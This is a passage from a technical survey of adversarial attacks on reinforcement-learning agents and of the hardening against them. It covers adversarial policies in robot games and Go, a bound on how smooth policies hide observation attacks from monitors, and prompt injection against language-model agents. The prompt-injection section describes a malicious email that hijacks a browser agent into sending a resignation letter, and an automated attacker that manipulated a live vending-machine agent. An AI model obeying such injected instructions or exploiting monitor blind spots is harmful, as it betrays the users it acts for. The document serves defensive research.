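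To correct such mistakes, Shefin and colleagues use the critics that estimate how each agent's value depends on all the agents' actions. Their method finds moments when a small change in one agent's action would have a growing effect on another's value, and follows the strongest such influence back from the suspect. The first alarm was right in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the task and learning algorithm. Tracing the influence back raised this range to 88.2% to 99.4%. The teams had only three or five agents, and the method assumes every failure starts with a single agent.

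Murimi tested larger teams, of 25 and 100 traffic lights that exchange information. After each run, the detector ranks the lights by how unusual they are, based on their behaviour (how each light's actions follow from its observations) and how much each uses information from its neighbours. With 10% of the lights compromised in the smaller network, combining both kinds of evidence gave an AUC of 0.843 when the attacker inverted the compromised lights' queue readings. Behaviour alone gave 0.917 when the compromised lights acted together. In the larger network, the combined evidence reached 0.982 for lights stuck on one setting and for lights acting together.

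No kind of evidence was best for detecting every attack, so Murimi argues that claims about resilience need to be tested separately for each attack. The AUC values measure how well the detector ranks agents, not episodes. Murimi used the true number of compromised lights to decide how many to flag, but an operator wouldn't know that number.

### Why smoother policies can hide an attack

Smoothing a policy can make an attack on its observations harder to detect. None of these papers proves this, but it follows from the definition of smoothness that Bukharin and colleagues used to bound the harm. If a policy is $L$-smooth, an attack that shifts an observation by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the action probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$ in total, which is a total variation distance of at most $L\varepsilon/2$.

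Consider a monitor that sees the true states and the victim's actions for $T$ steps, but not the forged observations. The argument with two parallel runs, which earlier gave a limit on harm, works here too. At each step the attacked and unattacked runs split with probability at most $L\varepsilon/2$, so the probability that they split at all is at most $TL\varepsilon/2$. If they never split, both runs contain the same states and actions, and the monitor raises an alarm in both or in neither. Whatever rule it uses,

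$$\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;\frac{TL\varepsilon}{2}$$

The policy here depends only on the current observation. The monitor may know the policy and the attack, and the attacker may remember earlier steps. A teammate that sees only part of the true state can't do better than this monitor.

The limit on harm is $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so halving $L$ halves both limits. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=100$, with rewards between −1 and 1. The last column shows the AUC a monitor would have if it could achieve the full difference $\Delta$ at every false positive rate, which is $\tfrac12+\Delta-\tfrac12\Delta^2$.

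| L | Limit on loss, out of a possible 200 | Largest gain in true over false positive rate | Highest possible AUC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | None | None | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.52 |

With $L=0.1$, a monitor that raises false alarms in 1% of unattacked episodes can detect at most 26% of attacked ones. The training that reduces the harm also removes evidence of the attack from the victim's behaviour, so an agent can be resilient to an attack without being aware of it.

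In the last row, the attack does so little that detecting it may reasonably seem unnecessary. With $L=0.1$, however, the theory still allows a loss of half the possible range, while even the best monitor misses most attacks. An attacker who has reached one agent's sensors may also go on to do something worse. Monitoring for longer helps, because the ceiling on detection rises with every step. Over 1,000 steps with $L=0.1$, the ceiling is above 1 and no longer rules out perfect detection.

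The ceiling doesn't apply when the attacker replaces the victim's actions, because those actions no longer come from the smooth policy. Kazari and colleagues' results on replaced actions are therefore consistent with the ceiling. So are the results of Shefin and colleagues, who found that the source was easier to identify with a learning algorithm they expected to produce smoother policies. In a team of five, the first alarm was correct 98.9% of the time with that algorithm and 88.1% with the other.

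A detector that can examine the forged observation may also exceed the ceiling, but only if it checks more than the agent's response. The method of Lin and colleagues receives the forged frame but compares only action probabilities, and for an $L$-smooth policy a forgery can raise the difference between them by at most $L\varepsilon$. If an operator has smoothed a robot's policy and still worries about forged tilt readings, checking the readings against a second sensor would work better than watching how the robot walks.

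## Does hardening hold against attacks it was not trained on?

If operators could trust a hardened policy against every attack, they would have much less need for a detector. Whether they can depends on how the policy responds to attacks it was not trained on. The two main forms of hardening lead to different predictions about that response.

A smooth policy should resist new attacks as well as old ones, provided they stay within the budget, because its protection doesn't depend on any particular attacker. A policy trained on attacked experience may resist only the kinds of attack in its training data.

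In practice, a penalty may not make a policy smooth enough. Sun and colleagues' learned attacker drove the reward of an ant agent trained with the penalty below zero without exceeding the budget. The best evidence on training with examples of attacks comes from competitive games, where the attacker controls an opponent and can affect the victim only through legal moves.

### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

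*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The games included a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues stopped each victim's learning and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The opponent could watch the victim act but had no access to its network.

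In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's readings of its opponent's position with fixed values. The blinded runner did worse than before against the normal blocker, but it won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, which had therefore been winning through what the runner saw.

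Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game. The runner could cope with strange opponents that hadn't been optimized against it, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. The attack was less reliable in sumo, where an agent that falls over loses. There the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim 88% of the time, but did worse than normal opponents against two others.

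The researchers then hardened the runner by continuing its training against the adversary. In a version described in Gleave (2020), *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, the runner faced the adversary in half of the episodes and a normal blocker in the other half. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker, while the one with mixed training became only somewhat worse at it.

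Gleave and colleagues froze the hardened runners and trained new adversaries against them. These adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had. They also beat the original runner, so their strategies were not specific to hardened runners.

The new adversaries lay flat and tripped the runner, whereas the first ones had made it fall without contact. Gleave takes this change as a sign that the hardened runners were "meaningfully more robust". That seems fair for attacks that work by confusing the runner, but the runner still lost just as often.

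### Further rounds and larger populations

 

Later studies of the same robot games retrained victims against stronger attacks. Guo and colleagues found in 2021 that retraining a victim on adversaries from a stronger attack could protect it against adversaries from weaker ones. But according to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), Guo and colleagues did not test the hardened victim against a new attack aimed at it. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) similarly reports that retrained victims became substantially more resilient to adversaries from several algorithms. These results suggest that protection can carry over from one attack method to another, but they are weaker evidence that it holds when an attacker trains a new adversary against the retrained victim.

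Czempin and Gleave suspected that hardened victims stayed vulnerable because they had trained against too few kinds of opponent. They adapted Vinitsky and colleagues' method of training against a population of adversaries to two-player games, used far more opponents, and tested each victim against newly trained adversaries.

One of their games was Laser Tag, in which two agents on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Victims trained through self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. Adversaries took longer to beat victims that had trained against 20 to 80 opponents, and larger populations generally helped, though the results were noisy. In the other game, training against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

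This protection requires a lot of training because each opponent trains for as many steps as the victim, so a population of $n$ multiplies the total by $n+1$. With 80 opponents, the defender needs about 2 billion steps, while Czempin and Gleave stopped their attackers at 50 million. A defender that can spare the computation may still find it worthwhile, because the population has to be trained only once and every attacker then faces a victim that is harder to beat.

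*SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of adversarial policies in multi-agent games where agents see only part of the state, argues that retraining may move a victim's weaknesses without removing them. It also considers keeping several policies and choosing among them at deployment. This made attacks somewhat less effective when the attacker had access to only a third of the policies, so part of the protection came from the attacker's limited access.

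### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have reflected a lack of skill. Go is a stricter test because the best programs are superhuman. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and it searches ahead before it plays. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move, where visits measure the amount of search.

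Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against a frozen KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute gradients through it. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. (A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.)

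The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the attack against the protected program, they got a different adversary. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

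This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, without the passing rule. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, so it was exploiting a particular weakness rather than playing better Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

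KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack.

### Three defences and their new attackers

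Tseng and colleagues tested more serious defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions, which had grown to a few tenths of a percent of its training games. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which a victim learned to beat the latest adversary and then an adversary learned to beat the new victim. In each round, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

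The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to evaluate. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and gave it no special training against attacks.

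The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each victim. Training costs include the earlier adversary from which each attack started.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's GPU-days | Share of victim's training cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
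| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 1,865 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final training adversary | 4,096 | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds, final training adversary | 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 1,401 | 5% | 81% |
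| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 2,632 | 467% | 78% |

(Wang and colleagues had estimated the cost of the original attack at 14% of KataGo's training rather than 10%.)

No defence withstood a new attack. All but one of the attacks in the table used some form of the cyclic trick. In the exception, the "gift" attack, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input.

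The variations in the cyclic attack look small to a human, differing mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. An amateur can defend against them almost every time by capturing the inner group first. The hardened programs were trained on many examples but still had not learned a general rule about rings.

The transformer's losses make it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the problem. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since an agent that only plays opponents with the same blind spot gets little training signal to correct it. The high relative compute in the last row is misleading, because most of the attacker's 2,632 GPU-days went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 409 GPU-days, compared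 with 563 to train the transformer.

### Agents that prepare for the wrong attacker

Forged observations raise the same question, but there the attacker has an explicit budget. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) compared agents under random perturbations with a budget of 0.15. Some were trained in alternation with PA-AD, Sun and colleagues' two-part attacker. Others were trained with WocaR, which estimates the worst case without training an attacker, or with RAD-PPO, the paper's own method.

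| Task | Training | No attack | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hopper | Against PA-AD | 3,449 | 1,564 |
| | WocaR | 3,136 | 3,242 |
| | RAD-PPO | 3,473 | 3,415 |
| Half-cheetah | Against PA-AD | 6,289 | 3,414 |
| | WocaR | 3,993 | 4,128 |
| | RAD-PPO | 4,426 | 4,387 |

The agents trained against PA-AD lost about half their reward to noise, normally the weakest kind of attack. Belaire and colleagues conclude that such agents resist only the behaviour they trained against. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a larger attack budget in testing than in training. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.075 for the hopper in 2020, and an agent trained with that budget would face errors twice as large as any it had trained on. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the hopper trained against PA-AD kept a reward of 2,521 under the PA-AD attack. Testing the same trained agents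 with the same budget for every attack would separate the two explanations.

RAD-PPO aims to keep the agent out of situations in which a wrong observation would be costly. Regret here means the difference between the agent's value without an attack and its value with one. Because this is hard to optimize directly, the method adds up an approximate regret over the episode. For an observation $z$ and an action $a$, each step contributes

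$$R(z,a)-\min_{s\in N(z)}R(s,a)$$

where $N(z)$ contains all the true states within $\varepsilon$ of what the agent observes. Suppose a car measures the gap to the vehicle ahead with an error of up to 2 metres. At a measured gap of 20 metres, keeping its speed earns 1 whether the true gap is 18 or 22, so the regret is zero. At a measured gap of 2 metres, the true gap could be zero, and a collision that costs 10 would make the regret 11. An agent that minimises the total keeps its distance.

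Smoothness doesn't reduce the harm once an attacker has changed the action. In Belaire and colleagues' tests on a simulated motorway, every method scored about 22 without an attack. Only 5% of attacks changed the action of an agent trained with RADIAL, the overlap penalty of Oikarinen and colleagues, but its score fell to 4.16. An agent trained with RAD-PPO scored 18, even though 10% of attacks changed its action.

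If the other figures are averages over all episodes, the scores can't be. With six attempted attacks and a 5% success rate, at most about 30% of episodes would contain a changed action, so the RADIAL agent's average should be at least 15. The scores may come from selected episodes, since Belaire and colleagues call this an example set. They are better read as an illustration of how much one successful attack can lower an agent's score than as a measure of overall robustness.

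Training against weak attackers may also explain why the methods compared with MIR3 often failed against newly trained attackers. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* argues that methods which train against many combinations of compromised agents can't explore each combination properly. The attackers used in training are then weaker than the worst case, so a dedicated attacker can still succeed.

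### Attacks that the budget leaves out

Even a perfectly smooth policy is protected only against changes within its budget. Belaire and colleagues justify a small budget on the grounds that larger changes are easier to detect. An agent may not detect a forged number on a speed-limit sign, but a simple check might catch a speed-limit sign that has become a stop sign. However, a limit on each pixel is a poor measure of what an agent would detect. Moving the ball in a Pong frame changes only a few pixels, but each by far more than the 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues allowed. The altered frame looks like an ordinary moment in the game, yet Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes the agent's action doesn't cover it.

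Raising the budget wouldn't solve this, because the agent has to move its paddle when the ball really moves, and a policy smooth enough to ignore a forged ball would also ignore a real one. An attacker who can generate realistic images could exploit this by changing what a scene means while keeping it plausible. To notice the change, the agent would need other evidence, such as its memory of where the ball was heading or a reading from a second sensor.

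Changes to the environment are a separate gap in the defence. If an attacker moves an obstacle or pushes a robot, the agent observes the new situation accurately. A smooth policy will respond much as it did in similar situations, but the limit on harm doesn't cover a change in the true state, because it compares two runs in the same environment. The adversaries in You Shall Not Pass attacked in this way. They controlled only their own bodies, and every observation the victim received was accurate.

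An attacker can also combine routes. For a policy with $L=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the earlier bound on harm allowed a loss of about 40 out of a possible 200. If the attacker also replaces the agent's action at a random 5% of steps, the chance that the attacked and unattacked runs split at any given step rises from 0.25% to about 5.2%, and the same formula allows a loss of about 169. Even a very smooth policy can therefore have little guaranteed protection once the attacker has some control over its actions.

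### What hardening does to the cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that hardening is useful even if it doesn't stop every attack, because fewer people can carry out an attack that needs more computation, more skill or better access. The Go results give this some support. After nine rounds of training, the victim beat all the earlier adversaries and was much harder to attack when it searched more. The separate adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and training it further did not help. A second adversary, trained starting from the original cyclic adversary, also failed at high visits.

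The only adversary that succeeded there was the last one in the training sequence, which had learned by attacking each intermediate victim. An outside attacker would normally see only the finished victim, so the hardened victim looks safer than the 59% in the table suggests, though an attacker could presumably train a similar sequence of victims with extra computation.

KataGo's history is less encouraging. Its networks received more and more training on cyclic positions, but the win rate of new attacks at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. The adversaries were different and built on one another, so this doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo weaker. But the results give no sign that attacks are becoming infeasible, an outcome Wang and colleagues had thought plausible with much more adversarial training.

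How attack and defence compare also depends on which computation is counted. Most of KataGo's computation went into learning Go. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days. If 0.3% of that went into cyclic positions, the defence itself took about 55 GPU-days, while adapting the May 2023 adversary to beat the May 2024 network took about 293. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

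Learning to resist a known attack therefore takes little compute. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. They propose faster ways of generating varied attacks, and training methods that search for new strategies automatically. Schott and colleagues describe one such method, policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly adds the best response to the current population and recalculates how often to train against each member. BATPAL's better results against new attackers also suggest that varied training adversaries can widen protection, at least in the teams that Kazari and Dán tested.

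The defender has to find the relevant attacks before deployment, and an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Updating the policy after each incident would reduce the attacker's advantage, but someone first has to notice the incident.

### How to measure protection against unknown attacks

No finite set of failed attacks can prove that a policy is safe, but researchers can measure how the cost of the next successful attack changes. Tseng and colleagues define a policy's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it with a given probability:

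$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\big\{\text{training compute of }\pi_{\text{adv}}:\;\Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}}\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\big\}$$

The adversary may use no more computation per move than the victim. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the training compute needed to win with probability $p$, since another attack might need less. For $p=0.5$ in a symmetric game, the compute used to train the victim is always an upper limit, because a copy of the victim would win half the time.

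A decisive test would harden the same policy by increasing amounts and attack each version afresh, using several methods and starting points not used in training. If the least computation needed for a successful attack rose faster than the computation spent on defence, hardening would become more worthwhile with scale. If attackers could still succeed with roughly the same amount of computation, more training of the same kind would not be enough. For forged observations, the test should also vary the perturbation budget and include plausible images outside it, to show whether failures came from overfitting to one attacker or from training with too small a budget.

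## Language-model agents trained to resist injected instructions

The agents now in wide use are language models (neural networks that read and write text) connected to tools such as a browser or an email account. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, so the earlier terms still apply. The agent's observations are everything it has read so far, including the user's request and any pages it has opened. Its actions are whatever it does next, such as clicking a button or sending a message.

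In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent reads, to make the agent do what the attacker wants.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on an agent built into a web browser. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent reads a malicious email telling it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf, and it does. The email really was in the inbox, so the agent's observation was accurate and a second sensor wouldn't have helped. The same was true of the runner that fell over at the sight of a blocker lying on the ground.

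### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI hardened the Atlas agent with a second language model that searches for injections:

1. The attacker writes a candidate injection, such as an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before it submits a final version.
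4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker according to whether its attacks succeed.
5. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it, so that it learns to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's task.
6. OpenAI releases the new agent, and the search starts again.

Steps 4 and 5 make this procedure similar to the alternating training of robots and their adversaries. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for the attacker because a harmful task can take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker may get no signal of whether its attack worked until the end. The attacker also receives the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

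OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger version. OpenAI trained one attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied set of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for making a defender fail, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the reward for completing the task, a defender could resist every injection by refusing to do anything. Vinitsky and colleagues had instead trained one agent against several adversaries. Using several defenders presumably stops the attacker from specialising in the weaknesses of one model.

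Training the attacker used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training (the stage after a language model's initial training on text). OpenAI then used the attacker to generate injections for training its next model, GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red was a strong attacker even outside its training scenarios. In a copy of an earlier red-teaming competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

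Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding its Claude models for recognising them and refusing to comply. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at discovering creative attacks. OpenAI's later result with GPT-Red suggests that this may no longer be true, at least where the scenarios are fixed in advance.

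### Text has no perturbation budget

The smoothness penalty and its accompanying limits on harm require a set of permitted observations, usually all those within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Text has no obvious equivalent. The number of changed characters is a poor guide to an edit's effect. Deleting "not" from "do not send the file" removes three letters and reverses the instruction, while a thousand extra words on a web page may not change what the agent should do. An attacker who writes the whole email also isn't restricted to small edits. OpenAI describes the places where an agent may encounter untrusted instructions, from calendar invitations to forum posts, as an "effectively unbounded surface area".

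The limit on harm for a smooth policy is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so it can't be calculated without a value for $\varepsilon$. If every possible text is allowed, the distance between the agent's responses to two texts can be as large as 1, and the theorem doesn't rule out any level of harm. Interval bound propagation also fails without $\varepsilon$, because it has to start from a range for each input.

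Smoothness over all texts would also be the wrong goal, because some small changes in text should change what the agent does, just as a Pong agent must respond to the ball. If a colleague emails to move a meeting by a day, the agent should change its reply. Whether the agent should act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and a measure of distance between texts doesn't account for either.

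Developers can still restrict where the attacker writes and how many attempts it gets. Each GPT-Red scenario specifies what the attacker controls, for example part of a file, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. The number of attempts then partly serves as a budget, and an attack success rate means little unless that number is reported with it.

### What the developers report

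When Anthropic first released its browser agent as a preview in August 2025, it reported an attack success rate of 23.6% without added mitigations and 11.2% with them. In November it published results for four models against a new attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The first four rows of the table give the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The other rows come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, as covered in VentureBeat's articles on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

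| Model and setting | Rate measured | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4, browser | Per attack | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | Per attack | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5, browser | Per attack | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | Per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Within 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
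| Opus 4.8, coding | Within 1 attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

In the November results, the improved safeguards outside the model reduced successful attacks more than changing the model did. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no more robust than Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 was 42% less vulnerable than either. Adding the improved safeguards to Opus 4.5 cut successful attacks by a further 82%, whereas the older safeguards had lowered its attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Successive models differ in more than their training against injection, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of that training.

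Measured resistance depends heavily on the test setting. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts without any safeguards. Against the later Opus 4.8, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded on coding tasks, but that test used an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. Because the two tests used different attackers, the results don't show whether the model had become weaker or the attack stronger.

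Opus 4.8 did worse in a browser. Professional red-teamers attacked it in 129 web environments held out from its training, and VentureBeat puts the hijacking rate before safeguards at about 31%. For its successor, Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

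### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

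The most likely reason for the gap is that the agent is more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. If half the scenarios were completely safe and an attack on the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%, but the rate for a hundred attempts would level off at 50%. Reusing the same idea across attempts would have a similar effect. The agent is therefore easy to hijack in some scenarios despite the low average, and an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose those.

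A single attempt can also reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read a page with an injection that works 1.4% of the time, the attacker can expect to hijack about 140 of them. Anthropic wrote of its own results that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

### Protection against other attackers

OpenAI's results against its own attacker, GPT-Red, are the most impressive. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which, judging by the name, imitate the model's own reasoning. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The test environments were new, but Sol had trained on injections from the same attacker.

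The gain was much smaller on attacks from other sources. Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, which arrive through third-party content, measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The next table combines figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), with figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

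| Model | Reported by Anthropic | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |

According to Anthropic's figures, training against GPT-Red hardly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on this benchmark. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI's own figure for Sol is even higher. The two companies evidently ran different tests, so it isn't safe to compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%.

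Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after more training of the same kind, did improve on outside attacks, but by much less than in OpenAI's internal test. In that test of indirect injections, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about three. Some of this external gain may come from added safeguards, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

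Like KataGo, OpenAI's models stayed vulnerable to new attackers after adversarial training. OpenAI had used earlier automated attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3, yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 then resisted GPT-Red. A test comparable to the one Tseng and colleagues ran in Go would require training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 or Astra. This would be harder for an outsider than it was in Go, since few attackers have OpenAI's computing power or can read the model's private reasoning.

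A small experiment gives more direct evidence of why protection can be narrow. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology hardened two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each with attacks from a different automated tool. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each hardened model. The most successful hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. This gap could be partly chance, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

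The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording that trick. Both tools include checks for variety, but these measure wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters.

Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on the hardened agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks worked on them before hardening. Independent researchers have found that attackers who know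 a published defence and adapt to it can often defeat it.

### Why developers keep other safeguards

Neither company claims that training solves the problem. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. The company aims to make attacks harder and more resource-intensive. Anthropic tells users that classifiers protect its browser agent but that using the agent "still carries inherent risks".

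Anthropic's classifiers are separate detectors that scan all untrusted content before the model acts on it. They look for commands in hidden text, altered images or deceptive buttons, and change the agent's behaviour when they find one. They can catch an injection that the model would have obeyed, but how a system responds to a detection also affects whether the agent can finish its task. PromptGuard, another detector, discards any document it flags, including any information the agent needed from it. In one test on Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

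Asking the user for confirmation limits the damage even when nobody has recognised the attack. OpenAI's agents are designed to ask before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI tested such a policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy lowered the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm, for example by leaking data, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests measured unintended actions by the agent, not its resistance to injections. The agent receives the policy as written instructions, so an injection might cause it to skip the confirmation step unless software outside the model enforces that step.

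OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to read all their email and take "whatever action is needed". An agent that isn't logged in to a bank can't send money from it, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

Monitoring reveals attacks that the developer didn't think of and that a fixed training set therefore lacks. OpenAI looks for injections in real use, imitates the techniques it finds, and uses them in training and in the other safeguards.

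## What robustness costs, and what can be guaranteed

Hardening can push an agent towards behaviour that earns less reward but is harder to disrupt. The extreme, which hardening rarely reaches, is a language-model agent that resists injections by refusing every task, or a robot that cannot be tripped because it never moves.

### Why preparing for the worst can lower the return

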